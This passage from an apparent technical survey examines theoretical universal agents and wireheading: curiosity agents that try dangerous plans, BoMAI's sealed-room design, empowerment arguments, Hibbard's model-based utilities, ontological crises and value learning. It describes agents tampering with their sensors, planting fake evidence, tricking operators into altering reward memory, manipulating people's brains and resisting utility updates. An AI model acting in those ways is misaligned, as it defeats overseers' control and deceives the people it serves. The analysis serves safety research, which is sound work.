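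The guarantee requires a bounded horizon, meaning the agent can't become ever more farsighted as it ages. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent without this restriction could have the same guarantee. Inq is also incomputable, as any policy with this guarantee must be.

In experiments averaged over 50 runs, an approximation of Inq did about as well as BayesExp in mazes of 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 tiles. In the larger maze, both did better than Thompson sampling, which picks one hypothesis at random, acts as if it were true for a while, and then picks again. The main weakness of the guarantee is that even an agent that destroys itself on the first step satisfies it. The tests could not show this weakness because the mazes contained no traps.

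### The cost of trying everything

The theorem of Cohen and colleagues about destroyed or incapacitated agents, mentioned earlier, shows that this weakness is more than a technicality.

For strongly asymptotically optimal agents, with probability 1, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation from which a fixed, computable plan would cause the event with at least some fixed probability, such as 1%. The paper's title comes from applying this theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed".

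The result assumes that the true environment is computable and contains no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum. This allows occasional maximal rewards but rules out receiving near-maximal reward over most of the agent's horizon forever. A delusion box that could hold the reward at 1 permanently would break this assumption. Cohen and colleagues add that BayesExp, Inq and the Thompson sampling agent try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

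The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tries some plan, such as jumping off a cliff, five times and never again. A second world could be identical to the real one until the sixth jump and give maximal reward forever after it. This world is computable, and the agent's entire experience fits both worlds equally well. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every computable world must come close to the best achievable value in this one, so it has to jump a sixth time. The same reasoning applies after any number of jumps.

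An agent that repeats a plan forever, with a 1% chance of destruction each time, has a 37% chance of surviving 100 tries and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test this. He thought it unlikely and never did, but it bothered him that he might be missing a great opportunity.

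For weakly optimal agents such as BayesExp, the theorem covers only opportunities that recur with a positive frequency. "Incapacitated" here means only that destruction has become inaccessible, which Cohen and colleagues admit can happen without any real loss of capacity. For example, an agent that kept making its backups more reliable could push the risk of destruction below every fixed probability. It would then satisfy the theorem without having been harmed.

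The theorem doesn't apply to AIXI, which isn't asymptotically optimal. AIXI maximizes expected reward, so it may never try a dangerous plan, and Cohen and colleagues call this reasonable given their result. KL-KSA also maximizes an expectation, so it avoids known traps.

BayesExp and Inq use KL-KSA's measure of information but are less cautious, because they apply it over shorter periods. In the earlier example of the door that may lead to an inescapable cell, KL-KSA with a long horizon leaves the door until last. Inq also considers one-step expeditions, which count only the information from the next observation. If no other single step offers as much information as the door's 1 bit, opening the door is the best one-step expedition, and with η = 1 Inq opens it immediately with probability 1/2.

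### BoMAI: letting a person explore

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that leaves exploration to a human mentor. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), is the one mentioned earlier that runs in a sealed room with an operator. It works in episodes, and opening the door ends the current episode.

At the start of each episode, BoMAI computes how much it expects to learn, about both the world and the mentor, if the mentor takes over. The mentor then chooses every action in the episode with probability

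min { 1, η × expected information gain }

When it is not exploring, BoMAI maximizes its reward for the episode according to its most probable model of the world. Information gain thus determines only the timing of BoMAI's exploration, whereas in BayesExp and Inq it also determines which experiments the agent performs.

BoMAI's reward eventually matches or exceeds what the mentor would earn, and its probability of calling on the mentor falls to zero. To see how often it might need help before then, suppose it starts with 1,000 bits of uncertainty and η is 0.1. In an episode where the mentor takes over with probability p below 1, the expected gain from a takeover is 10p bits, so the episode yields at least p × 10p bits on average. The total can't exceed 1,000 bits, so under BoMAI's prior, the expected number of episodes in which p is 0.1 or more is at most 10,000. The actual number could be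 much higher if that prior gave the true world very little weight.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that BoMAI eventually has no ambitions outside the room. Nothing it does can affect the outside world until the door opens, and by then it has received all the reward it cares about. But BoMAI could suspect that its true reward is whatever number a memory cell in the computer holds, and that it could trick the operator into having someone alter that cell later. This hypothesis fits all the evidence if no one has ever tampered with the memory.

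BoMAI's prior therefore penalizes models for the memory they use during an episode. A model that tracks the outside world while the door is shut should need more memory than one that treats that world as frozen until the episode ends. As the penalty increases, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models approaches 1.

This theorem depends on the assumption that every sufficiently accurate harmful model uses more memory than a perfectly accurate one needs. The evidence for this assumption is only a proof of concept, in which memory use grew with the size of the environment among above-median agents on the public OpenAI Gym leaderboard. BoMAI also needs hypotheses detailed enough to simulate the whole world, which makes it far from practical. Even a harmless BoMAI has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, and these will be correct only to the extent that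 the operator can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

The 2020 paper on curiosity gives a mentor's help to Mentee, an agent that works without a sealed room or episodes. Cohen and colleagues tested it over 20 runs in a 10 × 10 maze with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor had knowledge of the traps and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee called on it in about 7% of steps and got more reward than the mentor and three other agents, BayesExp, Inq and Thompson sampling. Those three had no access to the mentor's knowledge of the traps, so the test shows the value of a safe guide more than the superiority of an algorithm. Mentee can still blunder into a trap while pursuing reward, because its safety guarantee covers only exploration.

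### Does curiosity lead to power?

A mentor reduces the danger of reckless experiments, but the warning about the curious AI scientist is about power-seeking. Hayashi and Takahashi argue that universal agents seek power for its own sake as well as for the reward it brings. They base this on empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. An agent with four buttons has an empowerment of 2 bits if each button leads to a different outcome, and zero if they all lead to the same one.

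They start from Self-AIXI, a 2023 design by Elliot Catt and colleagues that learns to predict its own actions instead of searching through all possible futures. They add a term that compares this prediction, ζ, with the optimal policy, π*. Leaving out the details of the averaging, their central equation is

variational empowerment = empowerment − KL(π*‖ζ)

Variational empowerment is an estimate of empowerment. The KL divergence measures how far Self-AIXI's prediction of its own actions is from the optimal policy. As Self-AIXI learns, this divergence falls to zero and variational empowerment rises. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that AIXI, which Self-AIXI approaches in the limit, maximizes empowerment.

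That conclusion doesn't follow. Reducing the divergence closes the gap between the estimate and the agent's actual empowerment, but it doesn't increase the actual empowerment. An agent whose four buttons all do the same thing can learn to predict itself perfectly, which brings the divergence to zero, but it still has no empowerment. Showing that AIXI seeks power would require showing that it chooses actions leading to situations where it has more empowerment, and the equation doesn't describe how it chooses actions.

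Hayashi and Takahashi also define the outcome that the agent's actions influence as its history, which includes those actions. Taken literally, this definition means that the outcome always reveals what the agent did, so every situation with the same number of available actions has the same empowerment. The original Self-AIXI does not include the added term. The term's coefficient is positive in one passage of the appendix and negative in another, and the sign determines whether the term draws the agent towards the optimal policy or away from it.

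The result about Self-AIXI's performance is a theorem, but it comes from earlier work by Catt and colleagues. The abstract of the 2025 paper presents it as a new proof, while the main text credits the earlier work. The argument about power is in prose, without experiments. In its example, an agent chooses between two regions with the same short-term reward, and an empowerment-seeking agent would prefer the one that gives it more control. That preference follows from the definition of an empowerment-seeking agent, but the example doesn't show that AIXI or a curious agent seeks empowerment.

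Curiosity and empowerment can also favor different actions. A control panel with a thousand buttons gives KL-KSA a great deal of control, but no information if it already understands them all. KL-KSA would leave the panel for a telescope, which may teach it a lot about stars it can't control, unless it could use the panel to learn something else.

The danger comes from that exception. As Cohen and colleagues summarize it, the usual argument about power is that an agent with almost any goal is likely to seek a position that makes goals in general easier to achieve. Knowledge is one such goal, so the agent that dismantles a town to build an observatory needs no separate desire for control. This argument supports the warning about the curious scientist better than the empowerment equation does, although how far such an agent would go depends on its horizon and on what it still has to learn.

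## Hibbard's utility functions over a learned model

A knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing lasting from the delusion box, but its objective also gives it no reason to do the tasks people want done. In 2012 Hibbard proposed a design that would let people choose the task and still keep the agent from using the box. The agent infers a model of the world from its history, and its utility function is computed from the state of that model instead of directly from the observations. He calls this a model-based utility function.

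Hibbard drew the idea from his own motives. As he wrote, his dogs were out of sight, but he was confident that they were in the kitchen, and because he couldn't hear them, he believed they were resting. He cares about their happiness, and he judged them reasonably happy without currently observing them. A film on television wouldn't change that judgement, because he knows that films are make-believe. Someone who cares about dogs like this has a reason to avoid delusions, which would make it harder to know how the dogs are.

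### From history to model to utility

The universal agents described so far spread their belief over every program that fits the history. Hibbard's agent picks a single program, which may contain chance elements:

λ(h) = the program q with the highest P(h | q) · ρ(q)

Here P(h | q) is the probability that q produces the observations in h when it receives the actions in h. By Bayes' rule, λ(h) is the most probable explanation of the history. In Hibbard's illustration, the observations are 1, 0, 1 and the program prints 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, so P(h | q) is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.128. For a program that always prints 1, 0, 1, P(h | q) is 1. But if that program is four bits longer, its prior weight is a sixteenth as large. Its weighted probability is then 0.0625, compared with 0.128 for the random program, so the agent chooses the random program.

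Hibbard restricts the candidates to programs with finite memory, which makes the model computable in principle. In 2012 he knew of no algorithm for finding λ(h) exactly. *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* gives one, using the prior weight 4^(−|q|). Some program of length n just outputs the history, and its score is 4^(−n). Any longer program has a smaller weight and a probability of at most 1, so its score must be lower. The agent therefore only has to check programs of up to n bits. For n = 1,000 there are about 10^301 of them, so a real system would need an approximation.

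The second step is to compute utility from the model. Besides printing observations, the program q has internal states that the agent never sees. Let z be one possible history of those states. A program with chance elements can often produce the same observations through many different z, so the agent averages over them:

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

The function u_q encodes the designer's wishes and evaluates the world as the model represents it. Suppose u_q is 1 if the dogs are content and 0 if they aren't. If the probability that they are content is 90% under the model, then u(h) is 0.9, whatever the agent is currently observing. Line (3) of the planning rule uses u(h) like any other utility.

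An agent without a model can't evaluate anything in this way, so Hibbard has it use a training utility function until some step M. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he suggests Ring and Orseau's knowledge-seeking utility, −ρ(h), for this purpose. Information gain would be safer in the noisy worlds he has in mind. A designer may be able to set M from experience with similar worlds, or the agent can switch once its model predicts well enough.

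This design relies heavily on the training period to produce an accurate model. A universal agent explores to find out which of its hypotheses is right, but an agent that plans with a single program treats that program as true, so it has no reason to run experiments to test it. Hibbard expects that in many real settings the agent should keep learning after step M. It could alternate between its training and mature utility functions depending on how accurate its predictions are, similar to how BayesExp alternates between seeking information and seeking reward.

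### Why the utility function needs the agent's actions

Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent accepts a picture of the summit from the delusion box because its utility depends on observations alone. Hibbard's utility function also depends on the agent's actions, because the agent infers its model from both actions and observations. If the history contains the action that switched on the box, and the model includes what that action does, the picture that follows is not evidence about the mountain.

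Hibbard argues that if the utility function ignored actions, the agent couldn't account for its own blindness when evaluating a plan. For the same reason, he sees no contradiction between his result and Ring and Orseau's, which concerns utility functions that depend only on observations.

The designer of Hibbard's agent also doesn't need to list in advance which movements count as tampering. The agent learns during training which of its movements corrupt its observations, just as it learns what its other movements do.

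### A guess about a hidden variable

Hibbard's first example is a world with three variables, s, r and v, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step they change as follows:

- s becomes r XOR v, which is 1 if exactly one of the old values of r and v was 1. With probability 0.01, chance flips the result.
- r becomes the old value of s.
- v becomes the old value of r.

The agent receives two observations, o and p. Normally o equals s and p equals v, so the agent never sees r. It also has a switch, b, that lets it choose the values of o and p itself. This is the example's delusion box. The agent then makes a guess, a, and its utility is 1 if a equals r and 0 otherwise. None of its actions affects s, r or v.

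As long as chance doesn't interfere, the variables repeat a cycle of seven steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s (seen as o) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| r (never seen) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| v (seen as p) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A flip moves the world to a different point in the cycle or, from step 7, to a state where all three variables are 0. They stay at 0 until the next flip.

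During training the agent can discover that a third variable exists, because two variables have only four combinations of values and can't generate a cycle of seven. It can also discover that the switch changes its observations and not the world. If it turns the switch on for a few steps and then off again, the cycle usually continues from where it would have been if the switch had stayed off, so the position in the cycle must depend on something other than o and p.

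Hibbard wrote a short program to test all 1,458 candidates for the shortest possible set of rules, and only the XOR rule reproduced the cycle. He claims that the agent is very likely, but not certain, to learn the right model, because the flips might happen to coincide with some action, such as a = 1, and the agent could then learn a model in which that action causes them.

Once the agent has the right model, its utility is the probability that its guess matches r, given the history. If r is equally likely to be 0 or 1, any guess has a utility of 0.5. If r is 1 with probability 0.8, guessing 1 has a utility of 0.8. The agent does best when it is nearly certain of r, and it can stay so only by watching s and v. Hibbard concludes in Proposition 3 that the agent will never turn on the switch.

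In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard puts the agent's accuracy at 0.99 when it watches and 0.5 when it is blind. But his equations allow a watching agent to be right every time, since r takes the old value of s and the agent has just seen that value. One blind step lowers the agent's utility by 0.01 on average, because the agent has to calculate s instead of seeing it, and the calculation is wrong whenever a flip occurs. The agent would therefore accept a blind step in exchange for anything else it valued at more than 0.01.

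The figure of 0.5 is a limit that a blind agent approaches slowly. Suppose the agent knows all three variables and then turns on the switch permanently. It can still compute the cycle, but it misses the flips. One missed flip makes its estimate of s wrong in the repeating pattern 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, where 1 marks an error, so the flip matters at four of every seven later steps. After 70 blind steps, 40 of the possible flips affect the current value of r.

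Two errors cancel, so the guess is right whenever an even number of those 40 flips has occurred. For n possible flips with a probability of 0.01 each, the probability of an even number is (1 + 0.98^n)/2, which is 0.72 for n = 40.

| Blind steps | Possible flips that matter | Accuracy of the guess |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 28 | 16 | 0.86 |
| 70 | 40 | 0.72 |
| 140 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 350 | 200 | 0.51 |

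The agent's motive is therefore stronger when its horizon is longer. An agent that counts only the next seven steps would lose about 2% of its utility by spending all of them in the box, while one that counts the next thousand would lose nearly half.

### A guess about the next observation

In the second example, the agent can see the variable s but has to predict its next value. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new value at random, with each value equally likely. The observation o shows s unless the agent overrides o. The agent scores 1 whenever its latest guess matches the next value of s.

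An agent that watches is right for certain on three of every four steps and right half the time on the fourth, which makes an average of 3.5/4 = 0.875. An agent that keeps the box on permanently has no idea what s is and scores 0.5. (Hibbard's count assumes that the agent sees s before it guesses the following value. In his own framework each action comes before the observation at the same step, so the guess has to reach two steps ahead and the best average is 0.75.)

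Hibbard concludes that this agent won't delude itself either, but he compares only two plans, always watching and never watching. The agent could also watch for one step in every four. Once it has seen the new value, it knows s for the rest of the block, so it can spend the other three steps in the box without losing anything. This plan ties with constant watching, and the planning rule doesn't favour either. The example therefore shows only that the agent won't delude itself all the time, and it could still do so three quarters of the time.

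### When watching is worth something

Hibbard's general explanation is that the agent needs sharp estimates of the world's state to get high utility, and can get them only by observing. But a sharper estimate has no value in itself. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 when a greenhouse is warm and 0 when it is cold, and the agent thinks there is a 70% chance that the greenhouse is warm.

The agent can program the box to show a thermometer at 25 degrees. Its model includes the box, so its belief that the greenhouse is warm stays at 70% and its expected utility stays at 0.7. Hibbard's agent therefore gains nothing from the fake reading, although a reward agent would. If the agent looks at the real thermometer instead, there is a 0.7 probability that it will become certain the greenhouse is warm, and a 0.3 probability that it will become certain the greenhouse is cold. The expected utility of looking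 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0, which is also 0.7.

Looking raises expected utility only if the agent can use the result, for example by turning on a heater when it finds the greenhouse cold. If the heater then works at once, expected utility from the next step on rises to 1. But if the heater can safely run all the time, the agent can leave it on without ever looking, so the thermometer and the box have the same expected utility. A small advantage, such as the power saved by switching off a camera, could then lead the agent to choose not to look.

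This possibility is hard to see in Hibbard's examples because both are guessing games. The agent guesses better when it knows more about the state of the world, so assigning utility to correct guesses in effect assigns utility to that knowledge. In a task like keeping a greenhouse warm, knowledge adds utility only where it lets the agent prevent a serious mistake.

Hibbard concedes a related limit. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can calculate every later state, so it no longer needs observations. He replies in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that our universe is fundamentally stochastic and that no agent can learn to predict it perfectly. This answers the objection only for some tasks, because an agent doesn't need observations unless it is uncertain about something that would change its next decision. The world of the second example is also stochastic,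 yet the agent can ignore it for three steps out of four.

When observing is of no use to the agent, it is at worst indifferent to the box, provided that its model is right about what the box does. Even this is a large improvement on the reward agent. Hibbard acknowledges that he shows this with examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. He proves, under certain assumptions, that such an agent wouldn't choose to rewrite its own utility function, which would be another way for it to end up using the box. Everitt and Hutter later argued that some utility functions over states directly favor delusion.

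### Matching the specification to the model

The designer has to write the utility function before the agent has a model, so the function can't refer to the model's variables by name. In Hibbard's approach, the designer writes a specification instead, and the agent looks for something in its model that fits. In the guessing game, the specification is "the environment variable that is not observed", which r fits. A more realistic utility function might be 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise. The agent would then have to find John Smith and his health among the structures of a program it wrote.

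Hibbard distinguishes three cases, because the difficulty of defining a model-based utility function depends on what the designer knows beforehand. In chess, the designer knows the whole environment and can program the model by hand and define utility directly on its states. In the physical world, the designer knows a good deal, but the world is too complex to program. The specifications can then include descriptions, photographs, sound recordings or tables of numbers, and can identify people, companies, crop yields or the concentration of a pollutant. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, a model-based utility function is impossible.

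Hibbard doesn't think the other agents escape this last difficulty. A goal-seeking agent needs a goal defined in terms of observations, and a designer who knows nothing about the world can't tell which observations to choose. A reward-seeking agent simply receives a number, but he points out that assuming this number is an accurate guide to what the agent should do already amounts to significant knowledge about the environment.

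A specification may match nothing in the model, or it may match several things. The agent then either fails or keeps learning in the hope of finding a single match. Even after finding one, the agent may revise its model and have to match the specification again.

It can also fail by fitting exactly one variable, but the wrong one. If we replace r with its opposite, r̄, everywhere in the correct model of the guessing game and adjust the other rules so that the observations stay the same, the new program predicts exactly as well as the old one. The variable that neither observation shows is now r̄, so the agent guesses 0 when r is 1 and 1 when r is 0. It gets a perfect score under its own utility function even though every guess is wrong under its designer's.

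No observation could correct this mistake, because the two programs always predict the same observations. The agent avoids it only because the program with r̄ needs extra negations, which make it longer and give it less prior weight. In a programming language where both programs were equally short, the choice between them would be arbitrary. So what this agent pursues depends on its prior as well as its utility function.

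### Ontological crises

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, had described a sharper form of the difficulty a year earlier. An agent's ontology is the set of states or objects in terms of which it describes the world. In de Blanc's setting, a programmer who understands the agent's first ontology defines a utility function on it. Then the agent learns something that makes it replace the ontology, and the utility function no longer applies to anything.

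His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmer has defined temperature in terms of the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum mechanics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new ontology may not include them. The agent can predict its world better than before, but its goal is no longer defined.

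An agent like AIXI never has this problem, because its utility depends on its input and the set of possible inputs doesn't change. De Blanc finds that solution unsatisfactory because designers care about changes in the world, and reward is only a stand-in for them, which the agent may try to manipulate. He would rather keep a utility function over the world and translate it whenever the ontology changes.

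The translation is a map φ from states of the new ontology to states of the old one. If U is the old utility function, a new state x has utility U(φ(x)). If the map is uncertain, φ(x) is a probability distribution over old states, and the agent averages U over that distribution.

To find φ, de Blanc also introduces a map in the opposite direction. The agent should be able to translate a state from either ontology into the other, predict an action's effect there, and translate the result back to get nearly the same prediction it would have made directly. The two ontologies should also agree about what the agent will observe. He searches for the pair of maps that minimizes the mismatch, measured by KL divergence.

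He tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. It believes that the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the rightmost one. Then it discovers that there are five. The best map from ten runs of the search matched the two ends with the ends and sent the other three cells to these positions:

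| Cell in the five-cell corridor | Cell in the four-cell corridor |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability |
| 4 | 3 |

The translated utility is 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect. The translation is less obvious for a goal in the middle of the corridor. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four cells, the same map would give a utility of 1 to the fourth of the five cells and about 0.5 to the centre cell, so the agent would move to the fourth cell. That is reasonable if the programmer meant "one step from the right end" but wrong if they meant "third from the left", and the original utility function doesn't distinguish between the two.

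de Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states, it requires the agent to keep the same sensors and movements, and it would take too much computation for large ontologies. In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader agreed that the problem was important but thought it far too early to look for an algorithm, given how many hard philosophical questions the choice of an ontology involves. Another asked why the mismatch should be measured by KL divergence in particular.

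De Blanc suggests that in practice a programmer could define utility on one ontology and have it translated into all the others before switching the agent on. This would be an enormous task for a universal agent, because every program is a separate ontology and most programs contain nothing that resembles a corridor.

### What Hibbard can answer

Hibbard's paper doesn't discuss de Blanc's, but his design differs from it in a way that helps. De Blanc's programmer defines the goal inside one particular model, so the goal goes when the model goes. Hibbard's specification stands outside every model. A photograph of John Smith can help to identify him whether the agent's model consists of atoms or of quantum fields, because both have to account for what the camera sees. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* he describes the utility function as a procedure that the agent applies to whatever model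 it has learned, and that it should apply again as the model improves. (He later writes this as a function of two histories, one for learning the model and one to evaluate.)

He also expects designers of agents for the physical world to know enough about it to write specifications flexible enough to find a match, but he gives no method. His paper assumes that the utility function includes algorithms for recognizing people and objects, and it leaves the matching to them.

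In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answers the objection that all this requires an accurate model by saying that an agent with a bad model will run into much simpler trouble first. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. This reply works for errors that lead to wrong predictions, but an agent that binds its utility to the wrong structure may still predict everything correctly. For example, it could model both John Smith and a lifelike video of him perfectly, but attach "John Smith" to the video and devote itself to the health of the figure on the screen. The same problem arises in Cohen's example of the paper in front of the camera, except that his agent learns the wrong target from rewards, while this one gets it from a specification.

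In *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012), Muehlhauser and Hibbard disagree about how serious this gap is. Hibbard argues that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values, since those values are part of the world it models. Muehlhauser answers that being able to learn them doesn't give the machine a motive to pursue them. Designers would still have to write a utility function that picks out human values in the model, which he considers incredibly hard. Hibbard agrees that turning human values into a utility function raises tricky problems, and says he has no proof of a solution.

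His book sketches a way to avoid looking for values inside the model. He compares the problem to machine translation, where programs that learned from large samples of text did better than rules written by linguists. An agent with a good enough model of people could ask the simulated people, in ordinary language, to rate possible futures between 0 and 1. Nobody would need to understand how the program represents a person's values, because the answers come through the same channel as any other observation. The designers would still have to list the people to ask, and the agent would have to find those people in its model.

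## Utility over states can still reward delusion

In Hibbard's examples, an agent that cares about the state of the world gains nothing by falsifying its observations. But the state of the world includes the setting of the delusion box, so a utility function over states can reward a particular setting.

Everitt and Hutter construct such a function. Their agent takes a single action, which leads to a state s with two parts. One part is the delusion function dₛ, which turns the true reward into the reward that the agent receives. The other is the inner state x, which covers everything else, such as the position on the board in the case of their chess program. Let u′(s) be 1 if the program has won and −1 if it has lost, and define

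u(s) = dₛ(u′(s))

While the sensors are accurate, dₛ leaves numbers unchanged and u equals u′. If the program sets its sensors to always report a win, u(s) is 1 even when the program has lost. A program that wins 70% of its games and loses the rest expects 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 from playing without tampering and 1 from tampering, so it tampers, as a reward agent would, even though its utility function is defined on states.

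A designer could write such a function by accident. An accurate model of the agent's surroundings includes the sensor signal as well as the chessboard, and a vague specification such as "the result of the game" fits both.

### Utility that ignores the delusion

Everitt and Hutter prove that the motive disappears if utility depends only on the inner state, so that u(x, d) is the same for every delusion function d. The expected utility of an action a is then

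Σ_x Σ_d P(x, d | a) · u(x) = Σ_x P(x | a) · u(x)

because u(x) doesn't vary with d, which lets us add up the probabilities over d first. Two actions that lead to the same inner states with the same probabilities have the same value, whatever they do to the sensors.

Like Hibbard's agent when it has no use for observations, this agent is indifferent to delusion, because it acts only once.

The condition can also hold approximately. If the delusion function never changes the utility of an inner state by more than ε, the agent can gain at most ε by deluding itself. Everitt and Hutter suggest getting a small ε by scoring every short stretch of the state's description and adding up the scores. Suppose the description is a billion bits long, each stretch is 100 bits, and the delusion box takes up a million bits. The box then affects about 0.1% of the stretches, so it can change the total by about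 0.1% of its range. This only works for a designer who cares about all parts of the world roughly equally, so it wouldn't help someone who cares about one game of chess.

To apply the exact condition, a designer also has to specify which part of the state is the delusion. Everitt and Hutter expect this to be hard when the agent represents the world in an opaque form, such as a neural network.

Hibbard told Everitt and Hutter privately that his model-based utility functions differ in spirit from functions of the inner state. They reply in a footnote that a similar argument seems to protect both. The footnote doesn't explain the difference, but the definitions show one. Everitt and Hutter's utility agent evaluates the state that an action produces, whereas Hibbard's agent evaluates a history using a model it has inferred from a history. The theorem doesn't cover cases where the agent can influence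 that inference.

### Planting evidence for a better model

Hibbard originally defined both the most probable model, λ(h), and the utility, u(h), for the same history h. While the agent is planning, h is a possible future history that includes observations the agent will have arranged. If the agent judges each future by the model it would infer from that future, it can gain by planting evidence for a model in which things are going well.

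Take the agent that wants a warm greenhouse again. It hasn't yet looked at the thermometer, and two models fit its history:

- Under q₁, the greenhouse is cold. A candle held below the thermometer makes it read "warm" on 90% of steps.
- Under q₂, the greenhouse is warm, and the thermometer always reads "warm".

The models have weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent adopts q₁ and uses it to predict the effects of its actions. It has one match, so it can either try to light the heater, which works half the time under q₁, or light the candle.

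Under q₁, the thermometer reads "warm" four times in a row above the candle with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. Those readings reduce the weight of q₁ to 0.6 × 0.656 ≈ 0.394 and leave the weight of q₂ at 0.4, so q₂, in which the greenhouse is warm, becomes the most probable model. It stays the most probable if the agent never looks at the thermometer again. The candle is therefore worth about 0.66 and the heater 0.5, if we ignore the few steps that the readings take. The agent lights the candle even though in its own model the readings are fake.

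The trick works only if the agent switches completely from one model to the other. An agent that kept both models and averaged over them would start with a 0.4 probability that the greenhouse is warm. It would expect four "warm" readings with probability 0.794, and these would raise the 0.4 to about 0.504. Any "cold" reading would lower it to zero. The expected probability after the readings is still 0.4, so the agent gains nothing by using the candle.

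Planted evidence is also of limited use to an agent that does switch models. By the agent's own prediction, the chance that a given rival ever overtakes the present model is at most the rival's weight divided by the present model's, which is 0.67 here. If q₁ had a hundred times the weight of q₂, no arrangement of candles could give q₂ more than a 1% chance of overtaking it. An agent with many attractive rivals to choose from might still find planting evidence worthwhile.

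### Hibbard's two-argument function

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* separates the two uses of the history by giving the utility function two arguments:

u(hₘ, h) = proc(λ(hₘ))(h)

Here hₘ is the history from which the agent learns its model, and h is a longer history that it evaluates. The procedure proc turns a model into a utility function, for example by locating the greenhouse in the model. The book introduces this formulation briefly, as another way of writing a model-based utility function, but the formulation specifies which history determines the model. In the example, hₘ ends before the agent strikes the match, so λ(hₘ) is q₁. The agent then judges every plan by q₁, gives the candle a value of 0, and tries the heater.

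Hibbard uses the same separation against a different kind of manipulation. An agent that relies on simulated people's ratings could increase its utility by changing the people, such as by operating on their brains until they approve of everything. He adds a third argument, the history at which the agent consults people's values, and sets it to the present. The agent then simulates a person as they are now and lets them explore a simulated future before rating it. If the agent alters someone's brain to make them delighted, their delight counts only if the person would approve of it today.

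If the model is fixed, its errors remain in the utility function. Hibbard wants the agent to recompute both as it learns more, but then its present utility function may give it a reason to prevent the update. His book proposes doing most of the learning beforehand. A first agent only builds a model from a record of people talking to separate assistants, and a second agent later acts on that model. The first agent has no opportunity to plant evidence because it doesn't plan or choose actions in the world, and the designers decide how long it learns.

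### Agents that are unsure of their goal

Fixing the agent's judgement at the present doesn't suit an agent that is supposed to find out what its goal is. Daniel Dewey proposed such an agent, a value learner, in 2011. According to the wiki entry *Value learning*, it is comparable to AIXI but considers all possible utility functions, weighted by their probability. Its utility for a history h that runs to the end of its planning period is

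u(h) = Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

The sum runs over the candidate utility functions U, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one given h. Instead of choosing a utility function, the designer has to specify P(U | h), which determines what counts as evidence for each candidate.

The history has to appear twice on the right here, as it does in Hibbard's original definition. Suppose a delivery drone considers it equally likely that a customer wants a sandwich at the office or in the park. If the drone judged every future by its present beliefs, it would value either delivery at 0.5, even after the customer had told it where to go, so it would gain nothing by asking. If it judges each future by the beliefs it will have by then, it expects a value of 1 from asking first. The forum post *Value learners and wireheading* likewise concludes that a sandwich drone must evaluate its actions by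 the utility function it will have afterwards.

The post admits that this looks risky but argues that a value learner doesn't wirehead in the traditional sense, because changes to its utility function follow from P(U | h), which is part of its definition, not a physical object it could tamper with. This is true of the rule, but the agent may still be able to tamper with the evidence it applies the rule to.

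Whether it gains by doing so depends on where P(U | h) comes from. If the agent derives it by Bayes' rule from the same beliefs that it uses to predict observations, the average of its future beliefs equals its present belief, as for the agent with two models and a candle. Evidence that the agent knows is fake doesn't change its beliefs. The agent can gain from tampering when it predicts the effect correctly but treats the resulting evidence as genuine.

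### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning can have exactly this mismatch. The agent receives a reward, as a reinforcement learner does, but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. It has two sets of beliefs:

- B describes what will happen. B(s | a) is the probability that action a leads to state s, and B(r | s) is the probability of receiving reward r there. These predictions take tampering into account.
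- C describes the goal. C(u) is the probability that u is the true utility function. After receiving r in state s, the agent keeps the functions for which u(s) = r and discards the rest, as if the reward were always genuine.

The value of an action combines the two:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

The sum runs over all states s, rewards r and utility functions u. Every utility function consistent with the reward r has u(s) = r, so the average utility over these functions is r. V(a) is therefore the expected reward, and without a further constraint the agent behaves exactly like a reward agent.

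Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with a chess program that can either bring about a neutral position or lose. It considers two hypotheses, u₁ and u₂. Under u₁, which is true and has probability 2/3, losing is worth −1. Under u₂, which has probability 1/3, losing is worth 1. The neutral position is worth 0 under both.

| Plan | Reward the program expects | Belief in u₂ afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
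| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Lose, honest sensor | −1 with probability 2/3, otherwise 1 | 0 or 1 | −1/3 |
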